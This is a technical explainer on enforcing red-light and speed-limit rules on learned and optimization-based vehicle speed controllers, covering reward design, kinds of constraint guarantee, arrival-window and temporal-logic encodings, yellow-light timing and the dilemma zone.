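# Red lights and speed limits as constraints on learned vehicle controllers

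## The car, the signal and the learned policy

A car's speed controller decides, many times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake. Engineers can write its rules by hand, or they can train a neural network on a very large number of simulated or recorded drives, adjusting its parameters until it drives well by some measure. The trained network is called a learned policy, a function that maps what the car observes to an action such as an acceleration. In simulation, learned policies already drive smoothly through series of traffic lights and use less energy than human-like driving. But training alone does not guarantee that the car will never enter an intersection on red or exceed the speed limit. Researchers in control theory and machine learning have therefore tried to impose these two rules on the policy as constraints, and they differ over how to do it and how much they can prove about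 the result.

### Signals, and how a car reads them

A traffic signal has three phases for each approach to an intersection. Green permits cars to enter, red forbids it, and yellow warns that red is about to begin. The stop line painted across the lane marks where cars must wait. A car commits a red-light violation when its front crosses that line while its signal is red and no exception applies, such as a permitted turn on red after a full stop. Entering on yellow is lawful in some places, and in others only for a car too close to stop. *Platoon-Centric Green Light Optimal Speed Advisory Using Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter rule and counts yellow as red, which gives up a few usable seconds per cycle.

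A fixed-time signal repeats one schedule regardless of traffic, so anyone who has the schedule can work out when the light will change. A traffic-responsive signal lengthens or shortens its greens based on the cars its detectors register, so the end of the current green can only be predicted until shortly before it happens. The yellow can stay fixed even when the green varies. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the learned controller runs the signal rather than the car and allocates only green time; yellow always lasts 3 seconds and the phases keep their order.

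A car can detect the current phase with a camera if its software picks out the right lamp and classifies the colour correctly, but the image doesn't show how long is left before the light changes. Alternatively, the intersection can broadcast a signal phase and timing (SPaT) message by radio, giving the current phase and the time at which it should end. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Eco-driving* (Zhu, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) assumes that this message reaches the car 200 m before the light and is accurate from then on. *Eco-driving for Electric Connected Vehicles at Signalized Intersections* (Jiang, Zhang and Li, 2022) sets the range at 300 m. At 50 km/h, these distances give roughly 14 and 22 seconds of notice. The assumption that the message is accurate is easy to accept for a fixed-time signal but much harder to accept for a traffic-responsive one.

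### The motion model

For red lights and speed limits, what matters is movement along the lane. Let x be the car's position, v its speed and a its acceleration. The model is then

x' = v,  v' = a,

where the prime means rate of change over time. The controller chooses a, and only within limits. Yang and colleagues allow up to 4 m/s² in either direction and a top speed of 18 m/s (65 km/h), and update the acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Jiang and colleagues allow braking at 4 m/s², acceleration at 3 m/s² and a top speed of 50 km/h.

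The model leaves out steering, tyre grip, road slope and any delay between command and braking, among other things. Zhu and colleagues also simulate the engine, battery and gearbox, and their policy commands torques instead of an acceleration, but their car too moves only forwards along its route. The simple model still captures the central difficulty, which is that whether a car can stop at a red light depends on what it did several seconds earlier. A car travelling at 18 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 4.5 seconds and 40.5 m to stop.

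### One approach to one light

A car is 150 m from the stop line, travelling at 13 m/s. The light will stay red for another 15 seconds and then be green for 12. At a steady 13 m/s, the car would reach the line after about 11.5 seconds, while the light is still red. It could hold its speed, brake late, stop briefly and pull away again, or it could slow down at once, average just under 10 m/s, and cross the line soon after the light turns green. Slowing down early usually takes less energy because the car has less speed to regain.

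Reinforcement learning finds such behaviour by trial and error. At each time step the policy receives an *observation* consisting of the distance to the line, the speed and the state of the signal. Zhu and colleagues encode the signal as two numbers, the time until the next green starts (zero during a green) and the time until it ends, which here would be 15 and 27. Their full observation has nine entries, including the battery charge and the current and upcoming speed limits. The policy outputs an *action*, in this example an acceleration. A simulator then moves the car forward by one time step and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the result.

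The designer chooses what goes into the reward. Yang and colleagues reward speed and penalize energy use, hard acceleration among the vehicles behind, and any gap between the policy's proposed acceleration and the nearest safe one. They set the weights by trial and error, and warn that too much weight on safety and stability can leave the car standing still. Jiang and colleagues judged that a single reward for energy and travel time, given at the end of the approach, was too delayed to learn from effectively, so they added penalties along the way for driving below 1.5 m/s, jerky acceleration and lane changes. Their reward has no separate term for entering on red. A conventional car-following model caps the proposed acceleration to prevent rear-end collisions and speeding.

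Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Its effect is larger than it looks. With γ = 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the values in Yang and colleagues' set-up, a reward one second away counts for 35% of its face value and a reward five seconds away for about half a percent. With γ = 0.99, which Jiang and colleagues use, a reward fifty steps ahead still counts for about 60%.

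After each batch of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to a better total than expected more likely. Zhu and colleagues repeated this over 10,000 random trips of 5 to 10 km on a street map of Columbus, Ohio, which took 24 hours on a supercomputer node. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the car's computer only has to evaluate the network.

Imitation learning uses no reward and instead trains the policy on recorded drives, so that its action for each observation is close to the human driver's. The policy can then learn the drivers' bad habits, such as driving through a late yellow light, along with their good ones.

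### Why use learning at all

Most of this work concerns eco-driving, or choosing speed to save energy, here mainly by arriving at lights when they are green. In *Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale*, Jayawardana, Freydt and colleagues (2024) give what they call a crude estimate that idling and needless acceleration at signalized intersections, which eco-driving aims to reduce, produce up to 14.6% of the carbon dioxide from US land transport.

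Eco-driving does not require learning. The driving simulator *InterSim* (2026) includes a rule-based agent that divides distance by speed to get an arrival time, then uses the signal timing message to choose a type of trajectory and a reference acceleration. Such rules are easy to implement, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, but they can fail when the car ahead slows unexpectedly or another cuts in. Optimization methods do better by computing a whole speed profile from a model of the car and its surroundings, but they must recompute it repeatedly while the car is moving. In Zhu and colleagues' study, computing the ideal solution for one trip, which assumes advance knowledge of every light on the route, can take hours on ordinary processors. A learned policy does most of the computing beforehand. Yang and colleagues report that choosing each action on the road then takes less than 0.1 seconds.

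The other argument for learning is that traffic is hard to model. An optimizer needs a model of the surrounding drivers that is simple enough to solve and accurate enough to trust. Yang and colleagues doubt that one model can be both when human drivers react nonlinearly and differ from one another. Model-free reinforcement learning does not need equations for these drivers, only a simulator to train in. But the simulator still has to determine how the human drivers move, and Yang and colleagues' simulator uses a standard car-following formula. The advantage is therefore weaker than it first appears, because the modelling assumptions are still present in the simulator, where they are easier to overlook.

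The measured savings are good but come from simulation. Over 100 test trips, Zhu and colleagues' policy used 17.5% less fuel than a model of a human driver, with a comparable travel time. It also used 3.7% less than a trajectory optimizer, though it drove about 1 m/s slower, which may explain part of that difference. Jayawardana and colleagues simulated 6,011 intersections in Atlanta, Los Angeles and San Francisco and found that eco-driving cut emissions by 11–22%. If only a tenth of vehicles took part, the cities would still get between a quarter and a half of the full benefit. Cathy Wu, who co-wrote the study, explains in an MIT article that this is because when one car slows early for a light, the ordinary cars behind it have to slow too. Earlier studies reported savings from 2% to 56%, but Jayawardana and colleagues could not point to any large-scale deployment after nearly four decades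 of research.

### Constraints, penalties and the word "guarantee"

Designers can impose a red-light rule on a learned policy as a hard constraint or as a penalty. A *hard constraint* is a condition that every permitted action must satisfy, however much reward is lost. A *penalty* is a negative reward for breaking the rule, and other rewards can outweigh it. Under a penalty, the policy can still run the light, and training only makes it less likely to do so.

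Zhu and colleagues use penalties for both red lights and speeding. They report that their policy learned to obey the rules at signalized intersections, but say that negative rewards do not guarantee safety, and they expect a separate downstream module to handle the rare cases. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends a similar division, with penalties during training and hard limits when the system runs. The review reserves hard limits for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, since they require an accurate model and make the controller more cautious. It accepts softer treatment where the system can recover, for example from a small overshoot in speed. By that criterion, there is a stronger case for a hard constraint on red lights than on speed, because a car can correct a 1 km/h overshoot within a second but cannot undo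 crossing the line on red.

"Guarantee" is a slippery word in this literature, and a reader should ask which of three things a given author has in mind.

The strongest guarantee is **no violation in any case the assumptions cover**. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define it as a constraint that holds at every time step, and stress that any such guarantee can come only from the assumptions built into the problem. Their review assumes that the robot can measure its state, perhaps with noise, and leaves perception aside. A proof of this type about a car's motion does not cover a camera that mistakes red for green. A proof that assumes the message is accurate, as Zhu and colleagues do, would not cover a green that ends two seconds early.

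A weaker guarantee is **violation with at most a stated probability**. Brunke and colleagues state the probability for each time step, while *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) also gives a version for the whole run, P(any violation) ≤ δ. The period matters because a 20-second approach contains 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, so a policy that is safe with probability 99.9% at each step may still have up to a 20% chance of running the light.

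The third is **a limit on the average number of violations**, E[N] ≤ d, where N is the number of violations in a run and d is the limit. Wachi and colleagues say it is popular because the count has the same mathematical form as the reward, so existing algorithms can handle it. Brunke and colleagues place it on their lowest level of safety, alongside penalties.

At a single light, a car enters on red once or not at all, so the average number of violations equals the probability of one. Over a trip with twenty lights, the two can differ. An average limit of 0.1 violations per trip allows one trip in ten to contain a single violation, or one in a hundred to contain ten. It caps the share of trips with any violation at 10%, because the probability of at least one violation can never exceed the average number, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues also use. A limit on the share of trips with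 a violation does not cap the average at the same figure. If 1% of these trips contain a violation, the average could be anything from 0.01 to 0.2.

Discounting breaks even the implication that otherwise holds, from a limit on the count to a bound on the probability, because a violation late in the trip then adds less than one to the count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a suitably chosen cost, a limit on the total implies the probability bound exactly when the discount factor γ is 1. When γ is lower, the probability can exceed its bound δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ), where T is the number of steps, unless the designer tightens the limit. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) is more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that a limit on average cost only indirectly controls the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

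The practical meaning of all these figures depends on how many approaches a fleet makes. A fleet that makes a million approaches a day could stay within a bound of one violation per ten thousand approaches and still run a hundred red lights daily.

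## Writing the signal and the speed limit as constraints

A red-light rule concerns two quantities at once, the time and the car's position. Zhu and colleagues write it in a single line of their optimization problem:

(t, d_t) ∉ S_red,

where d_t is the distance the car has travelled by time t, and S_red is the set of all times and places at which a light is red. The speed limit takes one more line, 0 ≤ v_t ≤ v_lim,t. On paper both are hard constraints, although penalties take their place in training.

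### Red bars on a time-distance diagram

On a plot of distance against time, the car's trip is a curve that rises steeply when the car is fast and is flat when it stands still. A traffic light stays at a fixed distance, so it is a horizontal line, and S_red is the part of that line that falls in a red phase. These red segments are separated by gaps, and a trip obeys the light if its curve crosses the line through a gap.

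The car in the earlier example is 150 m from the stop line, moving at 13 m/s, and the light has 15 seconds of red left, then 12 of green. If 3 seconds of yellow and 30 of red follow, and the cycle then repeats, the first two red bars at a height of 150 m run from 0 to 15 seconds and from 30 to 60. If the car holds its speed, its curve hits the first bar at 11.5 seconds.

A computer works with separate time steps instead of a continuous curve, so applying the formula literally can miss a violation. With the one-second steps that Zhu and colleagues use, the car is at 143 m after 11 seconds and 156 m after 12. Neither point lies on the bar, although the car has just run the light. The program has to test whether the stop line lies between two successive positions while the signal is red.

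### From bars to arrival windows

Because the car never reverses, its curve passes the height of the stop line only once. The whole signal constraint therefore comes down to one number, the crossing time τ. Tzortzoglou and Beaver (2025), in *Mixed Traffic*, state it in this form, requiring τ to lie in one of several separate intervals that the signal sends to the car. If a green starts at g and the next red starts at r, the condition with a buffer b at each end is

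g + b ≤ τ ≤ r − b.

In the example, if the car may use the yellow, the windows without a buffer run from 15 to 30 seconds and from 60 to 75. The buffer allows for small errors, such as the car arriving slightly late. *Energy-Aware Lane Planning for Connected Electric Vehicles in Urban Traffic* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a margin of 2 seconds in time and 3 m in distance. However, taking 2 seconds off each end of a 12-second green removes a third of it.

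Some windows are out of reach. Tzortzoglou and Beaver's controller picks the earliest one that the car can still make, and tests this with

T ≥ (√(v² + 2aD) − v) / a,

where T is the time left until the window closes, D the distance to the line and a the maximum acceleration. For a car 150 m away at 13 m/s that can accelerate at 4 m/s², the right-hand side is 6 seconds. But such a car would cross the line at 37 m/s, or 133 km/h. They therefore add another test, T ≥ 2D/(v_max + v), which gives 9.7 seconds for a top speed of 18 m/s. This one errs in the other direction. By accelerating to 18 m/s and holding it, the car could arrive in 8.5 seconds, so the test discards some greens that the car could lawfully catch. Tzortzoglou and Beaver acknowledge this and expect that delays at busy intersections would often force a later crossing anyway. *Safe and Efficient Coexistence of Autonomous Vehicles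 with Human-Driven Traffic* (2025) has an exact version, with one formula for a car that reaches top speed before the light and another for a car that does not.

### This green or the next

An optimizer can handle a single window easily, but a choice between two windows is harder because the set of lawful plans is no longer *convex*, meaning that a blend of two lawful plans can be unlawful. If we ignore the initial braking, the example car crosses on green after 25 seconds at a steady 6 m/s, or after 62.5 seconds at a steady 2.4 m/s. Averaging the two plans gives a steady 4.2 m/s, which brings the car to the line after about 36 seconds, in the middle of the red.

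Fast solvers rely on convexity, which guarantees that a plan no small change can improve is the best plan overall. Two green windows break this guarantee. A solver can return the best plan for catching the first green even when waiting for the second would use less energy, because any gradual change from one plan to the other passes through plans that cross on red.

One answer is to give the solver variables that can only be 0 or 1. Hasanzadeh, Kargarian and Farasat (2026), in *Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic*, use a variable β_k that equals 1 if the car enters the intersection at time step k. Simplified, and with x_k for the position of the front bumper and D for the position of the line, their constraints are

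Σ β_k = 1,  β_k ≤ Γ_k,
x_k ≥ D − M(1 − β_k),
x_(k−1) ≤ D + M(1 − β_k).

The sum makes the solver choose exactly one entry step. Γ_k is 1 if the signal schedule permits entry at step k and 0 otherwise. M is a number larger than any distance in the problem. When β_k is 1, the terms with M vanish, and the car must be short of the line at step k − 1 and at or past it at step k. The constraint therefore also works when the line falls between the car's positions at two consecutive steps. When β_k is 0, the terms with M are so large that both inequalities hold wherever the car is.

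Hasanzadeh and colleagues tested this in ten simulated road scenarios with 81 starting conditions each. Their planner found a feasible plan in all 810 cases, but so did a simple rule-following controller with no optimization. The integers therefore improved the driving more than the compliance, and even the driving improved only slightly. Planning the motion alone used 0.44 kWh per km, compared with 0.48 for the rule-following controller. Most of the saving came from also planning the engine and battery at the same time, which reduced energy use to 0.30 kWh per km.

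The other usual method is to solve an ordinary optimization problem for each choice and keep the best result. Kim and colleagues consider a two-lane road, which gives four choices: pass the next light or wait, in either lane. Fixing the choice removes the either-or constraint. A car that passes must be beyond the line by a certain time, and a car that waits must stay short of it until a certain time. (The paper prints these two inequalities the wrong way round, apparently by mistake.) This works well for one light, but two windows at each of ten lights give 1,024 combinations, so Kim and colleagues solve the full problem only as far as the next light. For the lights beyond it, they search a graph in which the car passes each light at one of six speeds, from 5 to 10 m/s, and drives at constant speed in between.

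A planner can also set the crossing time before it optimizes anything else. In *Energy-efficient predictive control for connected, automated driving under localization uncertainty* (2024), a search for a "green wave" sets the time step by which the car must cross each light, favouring average speeds close to those of the surrounding traffic. Without this deadline, according to the paper, the most efficient plan would be to crawl. The deadline alone would still allow the car to cross early on red, so the paper adds the signal rule separately. *Integrated Routing and Intersection Control for Mixed Traffic* (2026) uses a simpler rule to estimate delays: a vehicle that arrives on green crosses at once, and any other vehicle crosses at the start of the next green.

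### The rule in temporal logic

Arrival windows suit a rule about one crossing. For rules that combine several conditions over time, researchers often use *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how a quantity changes. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as 150 − x ≥ 0 for "the car is short of the line". The operator G with an interval means "at every time in this interval", F means "at some time in this interval", and the usual "and", "or" and "not" join statements together. For the red between 30 and 60 seconds, the rule is

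G[30,60] (150 − x ≥ 0)  or  G[30,60] (x − 150 > 0).

In words, the car must stay short of the line for the whole red or be past it for the whole red. This "or" is the either-or choice from the previous section.

*Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning* (Waqas, Naik and colleagues, 2022) avoids an "or" in the constraint by changing which signal's line it applies to. While the next signal is red, the car must stay behind that signal's line by a distance that grows with its speed. While the next signal is not red, the same inequality applies to the line of the signal after it. During the yellow phase, the car must go from satisfying this looser condition to satisfying the tighter one. In a simulation with ten unsynchronized signals, the car never crossed on red.

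As well as a true-or-false result, temporal logic has a *robustness score*, which measures by how much a trip satisfies or breaks a rule. The score is positive if the trip satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. *STL-GCS* (De Carli, Marchesini and Dimarogonas, 2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the standard definition. The score of an inequality h ≥ 0 is the value of h. "Always" and "and" take the minimum of the scores they cover, "at some time" takes the maximum, and "not" reverses the sign. The rules for "and" and "not" together imply that "or" also takes the maximum.

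Since the car never reverses, the score for the red phase above reduces to

ρ = max(150 − x(60), x(30) − 150).

In the plan with a steady speed of 6 m/s, the car is at 180 m when the red begins, which scores 30. In the averaged plan, at 4.2 m/s, the car is at 126 m when the red begins, still short of the line, and at 252 m when the red ends, so the plan scores −24. A car that waits 1 m behind the line scores 1.

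The score is convenient because an optimizer can try to raise it, but a single number omits much about how the car drove. A car that enters at 18 m/s a tenth of a second after the red begins scores −1.8, the same as a car that creeps 1.8 m over the line just before the green. Among cars that wait, those that stop further back score higher, so a planner that maximizes the score would leave a long empty gap at every light. Because "always" and "and" take a minimum, a trip with one violation can score the same as a trip with ten.

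Combining rules makes this worse. The signal score is in metres and the speed-limit score is in metres per second, but the minimum compares them as if they had the same unit. If a car runs a light with a score of −24 and also exceeds the limit by 3 m/s, the combined score is −24, the same as if it had not been speeding. An engineer can rescale the scores, but the choice of scale then determines which rule dominates. The score is a reasonable measure of margin for one rule at one light, but a poor summary of how lawfully a car drove over a whole trip.

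### Yellow lights

So far, the window has ended when the red begins. This is correct under a *permissive* yellow law, which lets a car enter the intersection at any time before the red. Under a *restrictive* law, depending on its wording, a car may enter on yellow only if it can clear the intersection before the red, or only if it cannot stop safely. These two conditions lead to quite different mathematical constraints.

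If the condition is clearing the intersection, the window closes earlier, by an amount that depends on speed. A car of length L crossing an intersection of width W at speed v takes (W + L)/v to clear it, so on yellow it must enter by

τ ≤ r − (W + L)/v.

A 5 m car travelling at 13 m/s takes 1.9 seconds to clear a 20 m intersection, so it can lawfully enter only during the first 1.1 seconds of a 3-second yellow if it is to clear before the light turns red. At 8 m/s it takes 3.1 seconds, so it cannot lawfully enter on yellow at all.

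If a car may enter on yellow only when it cannot stop, a bar on the time-distance diagram can no longer represent the rule. Whether the car may enter depends on whether its stopping distance was longer than its distance to the line when the yellow began. Two cars can therefore cross the line at the same instant, one lawfully and the other unlawfully because it could have stopped. The constraint has to include speed, and the controller has to store the car's position and speed at the moment the light changed.

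Eco-driving papers treat yellow in different ways, and a claim of "no violations" depends on that treatment. Waqas and colleagues count yellow as not red, which matches only permissive law. Yang and colleagues count it as red, which satisfies both kinds of law, but the car must know in advance when the green will end, or it will sometimes be too close to stop when the light turns yellow. Zhu and colleagues describe signal timing with two numbers and no separate value for yellow, so the designer has to count it as either red or green.

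Hasanzadeh and colleagues use a constraint that is close to the restrictive rule but stricter in one respect. Their indicator Γ_k allows entry only if the car can clear the whole intersection while the signal still permits it, so it can forbid entry even on green. However, the planner computes Γ_k before it chooses the car's speed, so Γ_k must rely on an assumed crossing time. A car that crosses more slowly than assumed could still be inside the intersection when the red begins, because none of the signal constraints makes it leave by a deadline.

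### Turns on red and signals for single lanes

The red-light constraint may have an exception for turning cars, whose terms depend on the law. *REDriver* (2024), which checks an automated car's plans against traffic rules written in a language based on signal temporal logic, quotes Article 38(3) of the Chinese rules. The article prohibits passing on red but lets vehicles turn right if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. As quoted, it does not require a full stop. Tzortzoglou and Beaver assume that the car must first stop at the light and check for traffic before turning.

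In both versions, the engineer still has to express "without hindering" as an inequality. *REDriver*'s language has functions that test whether a vehicle or pedestrian with priority is within n metres, and someone has to choose n. Tzortzoglou and Beaver instead compare how long the turning car needs to reach the point where the paths meet, starting from rest, with how soon the nearest car on the main road could get there if it accelerated as hard as possible. Assuming maximum acceleration makes the test cautious, but it still depends on sensors that measure the other car's position and speed accurately.

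The full-stop rule also requires memory, because a car moving slowly past the line may or may not have just stopped. Zhu and colleagues use a network that carries information from one step to the next, partly because their policy has to handle stop signs as well as lights.

Many intersections have separate signals for separate lanes, such as a red arrow for left turns beside a green for traffic going straight. Each lane then has its own set of red bars, and the car must obey the set for the lane it is in when it crosses. *Distributed Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming for Mixed-Traffic Intersection Control* (2025) models an intersection with 12 lanes and gives each one a variable that is 0 for red and 1 for green at every time step. In Hasanzadeh and colleagues' planner, the speed limit and the space beyond the intersection vary by lane, but the permission to enter does not, so the permission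 would need another index to represent a turn arrow. On the road, the car also has to identify its own lane correctly, because an error of one lane can make it treat a red as a green even when the signal data is correct.

### The speed limit

A posted limit belongs to a place, so the natural constraint is

v(t) ≤ v_lim(x(t)).

When the limit drops ahead, the car has to slow down before it gets there. If the lower limit v₂ begins at position x_c and the car brakes at a rate b, then its speed on the way must satisfy

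v² ≤ v₂² + 2b(x_c − x).

To slow from 18 m/s to 10 m/s by the time it reaches the sign, a car must start braking 28 m before it if it brakes at 4 m/s², or 56 m before it at 2 m/s². The controller therefore needs the lower limit and the distance to it in advance. Zhu and colleagues assume that this information comes from a map and satellite positioning.

The planner chooses x(t), so the speed limit at a given moment depends on the plan. Some planners avoid this by making the limit a function of time. Hasanzadeh and colleagues set each lane's speed cap at each time step to the lower of the posted limit and the speed at which a bend becomes uncomfortable. Waqas and colleagues change the limit every 50 seconds, which they concede may be unrealistic.

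Time-indexed speed limits are correct only if the car is where the planner assumed it would be. Suppose the limit drops from 18 to 10 m/s at 300 m, and the planner assumes an average speed of 15 m/s and so applies the lower limit from 20 seconds on. A car that averages 12 m/s has to slow down 60 m too early. A car that drives at 18 m/s reaches the sign after 16.7 seconds and then speeds for 60 m without violating any constraint in the program. A planner can avoid this by using steps of distance instead of time. The speed limit is then a fixed upper bound at each step, and the signal becomes a constraint on the car's arrival time at the stop line.

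### What the encodings require and what they cost

The encodings describe much the same rule but require different information and different amounts of computing. The times below come from different computers and problems, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Encoding | Information required | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set S_red | Red times of every light in the plan | Trivial to check a given trip. Finding the best trip takes hours on ordinary processors, or seconds on a graphics processor (Zhu and colleagues) |
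| Earliest reachable window | Coming greens, distance, speed, acceleration limit | A few formulas at each step (Tzortzoglou and Beaver) |
| One problem per choice | The same, plus the predicted motion of the cars ahead | Four problems of 140 steps, once per second (Kim and colleagues) |
| Integer variables | Signals, lanes and traffic for the whole plan | For 240 steps, 0.8 seconds for the motion alone and 15 seconds with the engine and battery (Hasanzadeh and colleagues) |
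| Temporal logic | The times and places in every statement | Exponential in the worst case with integer variables (De Carli and colleagues); one small quadratic program per step in the simpler form (Waqas and colleagues) |

To avoid the exponential computation time, De Carli and colleagues divide time and space into convex regions, connect the regions that a robot can move between, and search for the shortest route through the resulting graph. On the time-distance diagram, every gap between two red bars would be such a region. The method usually finds only an approximate optimum, but any complete route it returns satisfies the rule.

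A plan that takes 15 seconds to compute may be acceptable before departure, but that is far too slow for a car that has to react to a braking vehicle ahead. A learned policy avoids this delay on the road, but checking its actions against S_red still requires the signal schedule. Zhu and colleagues' policy receives the timing of the next light only. A check limited to that information cannot determine whether speeding up to pass the next light on green will leave the car too close to the light after it when that one turns red.

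## Finding the last point at which the car can still obey

A constraint that only forbids crossing the line on red takes effect too late. Suppose a program checks every 0.1 seconds whether the next action would carry the car over the line during a red. At 18 m/s the car covers 1.8 m per step, so every action passes the check until the car is less than 1.8 m from the line. Stopping in that distance would take a deceleration of 90 m/s², about nine times gravity. A car that brakes at 3 m/s² would cross the line at 17.7 m/s. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 60 m before the line.

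Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, distinguishes states that satisfy a constraint now from states in which the robot can keep satisfying it. In the dissertation's example, a robot driving straight at a wall can no longer avoid a collision once the wall is closer than its braking distance, even though it hasn't hit the wall yet. A stop line at a red light is the same kind of obstacle, except that it stops being one when the light turns green.

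### Stopping distance

A car doesn't start to slow at the instant its light changes. The controller has to register the change and the brakes have to respond, and during this delay δ the car covers vδ at its original speed. If it then brakes at a constant rate b, it takes v/b seconds to stop at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The stopping distance is therefore

d_stop = vδ + v²/(2b).

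At 18 m/s, with δ = 0.5 s and b = 3 m/s², the car covers 9 m before it begins to slow and 54 m while braking, so it needs 63 m and 6.5 seconds to stop. At half the speed it needs only 18 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The value of b is partly a choice. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) grades automated cars on how they respond to a yellow light in tests at 5 m/s. It classes a stop as normal if it needs up to 3.0 m/s², assertive if it needs 3.0 to 4.5 m/s², and aggressive if it needs more. Braking at 4.5 m/s² would cut the 63 m stopping distance to 45 m, but the driver behind might not stop as quickly.

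### The dilemma zone

Suppose that 18 m/s is also the speed limit, so the car cannot lawfully speed up, and that the yellow lasts 3 seconds, in which the car covers 54 m. The car can reach the line before the red if it is closer than 54 m when the yellow begins, and it can stop in time if it is at least 63 m away. Between 54 and 63 m it can do neither. A car 58 m from the line would stop 5 m past it if it braked, and would cross 0.2 seconds into the red if it kept going.

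*The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow* (Gazis, Herman and Maradudin, 1960) analyses this predicament and reports observations of how motorists behaved in it. Traffic engineers call the stretch of road a dilemma zone, but they also use the term for a different problem, the indecision of drivers who could either stop or go. *Guidelines for Timing Yellow and Red Intervals at Signalized Intersections* (McGee, Moriarty and colleagues, 2011) reports that this indecision typically occurs between 2.5 and 5.5 seconds from the line and that no length of yellow removes it. A fixed rule removes this indecision for an automated car, but the human driver behind may still expect the opposite choice.

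The zone in which the car can do neither has a length of

v(δ + v/(2b) − Y),

where Y is the duration of the yellow. It vanishes when

Y ≥ δ + v/(2b),

which in the example is 3.5 seconds. Braking harder also removes it. At 3.6 m/s² the car can stop in 54 m, so the 3-second yellow is long enough. Whether a car is in a dilemma zone therefore depends on how hard its designer will let it brake.

### How engineers set the yellow

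Traffic engineers use the same formula with values for human drivers. McGee and colleagues recommend a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 10 ft/s², or 3.05 m/s². They checked both figures against video of about 7,500 vehicles on more than 80 approaches in five US states. At 18 m/s, the formula gives a yellow light of just under 4 seconds. An automated car that responds in half a second has some slack, since it can pass the light from up to 71 m away and stop from as close as 63 m.

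These values have changed over time. A 1965 handbook suggested a deceleration of 15 ft/s², which for 18 m/s gives 3.0 seconds, the yellow that created the dilemma zone in the example. For the speed, McGee and colleagues recommend using the one that 85% of drivers do not exceed. They found it to be about 7 mph (3 m/s) above the posted limit, so a yellow timed for the limit is too short for many drivers. Some agencies don't use this formula and instead set one yellow duration for a whole area or divide the speed in miles per hour by ten. A controller therefore needs the actual duration of the yellow at the light ahead and cannot safely work it out from the speed limit.

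A car that slows down to turn takes longer to reach the line, so the standard formula gives it too little time. SSTI's *New ITE guidelines for yellow light timing* (2020) describes an extended equation, due to Mats Järlström, in which the driver reacts, brakes to a turning speed v_e and continues at that speed. A car just too close to stop then needs

Y = δ + (v − v_e/2)/b.

This formula reduces to the standard one when v_e equals v. For a car slowing from 18 to 8 m/s, it gives 5.2 seconds instead of the standard formula's 3.5.

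Slow cars can also have trouble if the law requires them to clear the intersection before the light turns red. Suppose a car at 6 m/s is 6 m from the line and has to travel another 25 m past it to clear. With no response delay and braking at 3 m/s², it can just stop at the line. Clearing takes 5.2 seconds at a steady speed, or 3.0 seconds if the car accelerates at 3 m/s². *Polling-systems-based Autonomous Vehicle Coordination in Traffic Intersections with No Traffic Signals* (2016) sets the length of the yellow to the time a car at top speed needs, here 4.4 seconds, and states that no other starting position or speed requires longer. In this example, that is true only if the slow car speeds up on yellow.

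### The recoverable set for one light

The *recoverable set* contains every combination of position, speed and time from which some available sequence of actions still obeys every rule. Derajić calls its counterpart for a fixed environment the maximal safe set, and other researchers call it the viability kernel. The recoverable set for a single light can be worked out by hand.

Let D be the distance to the stop line and T the time until the red begins. The car is in the set if it satisfies at least one of two conditions:

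- it can stop: D ≥ vδ + v²/(2b);
- it can pass: D ≤ d_max(v, T), where d_max is the greatest distance the car can lawfully cover in the time T.

At the 18 m/s limit, d_max is 18T. With 6 seconds left before the red, the car can pass from up to 108 m and can stop from 63 m or more, so every distance is in the set. With 3.5 seconds left, the passing and stopping regions just meet at 63 m. After that, the gap between them grows by 18 m every second.

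During a red, knowing when the green starts enlarges the set, because the car needs only to stay behind the line until then. If the green starts in T_g seconds, and the car would still be moving at that moment under full braking, then it needs

D ≥ vT_g − b(T_g − δ)²/2.

With 2 seconds of red left, a car at 18 m/s needs 33 m instead of 63 m. It brakes to 13.5 m/s and reaches the line just as the light turns green. A car that detects the red light but has no timing information has to assume the light will stay red, so it needs the full 63 m.

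Other traffic can rule out passing through the intersection. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) requires that a car entering the intersection be able to stop behind any obstacle beyond it, such as a queue of cars.

### Acting before the yellow

A car can avoid the dilemma zone even if it knows only how long the yellow lasts. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* formulates the rule for such a car: it may commit to crossing only if it would reach the intersection before the red even when the yellow begins immediately after the decision. Otherwise it must still be able to stop. With a 3-second yellow, a car at 18 m/s fails both tests between 54 and 63 m. It can avoid this by approaching at a speed of at most

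v = 2b(Y − δ),

which is 15 m/s here. At that speed it can stop in 45 m and also covers 45 m during the yellow, so there is no gap. But the car has to slow down for every green light, including those that were going to stay green.

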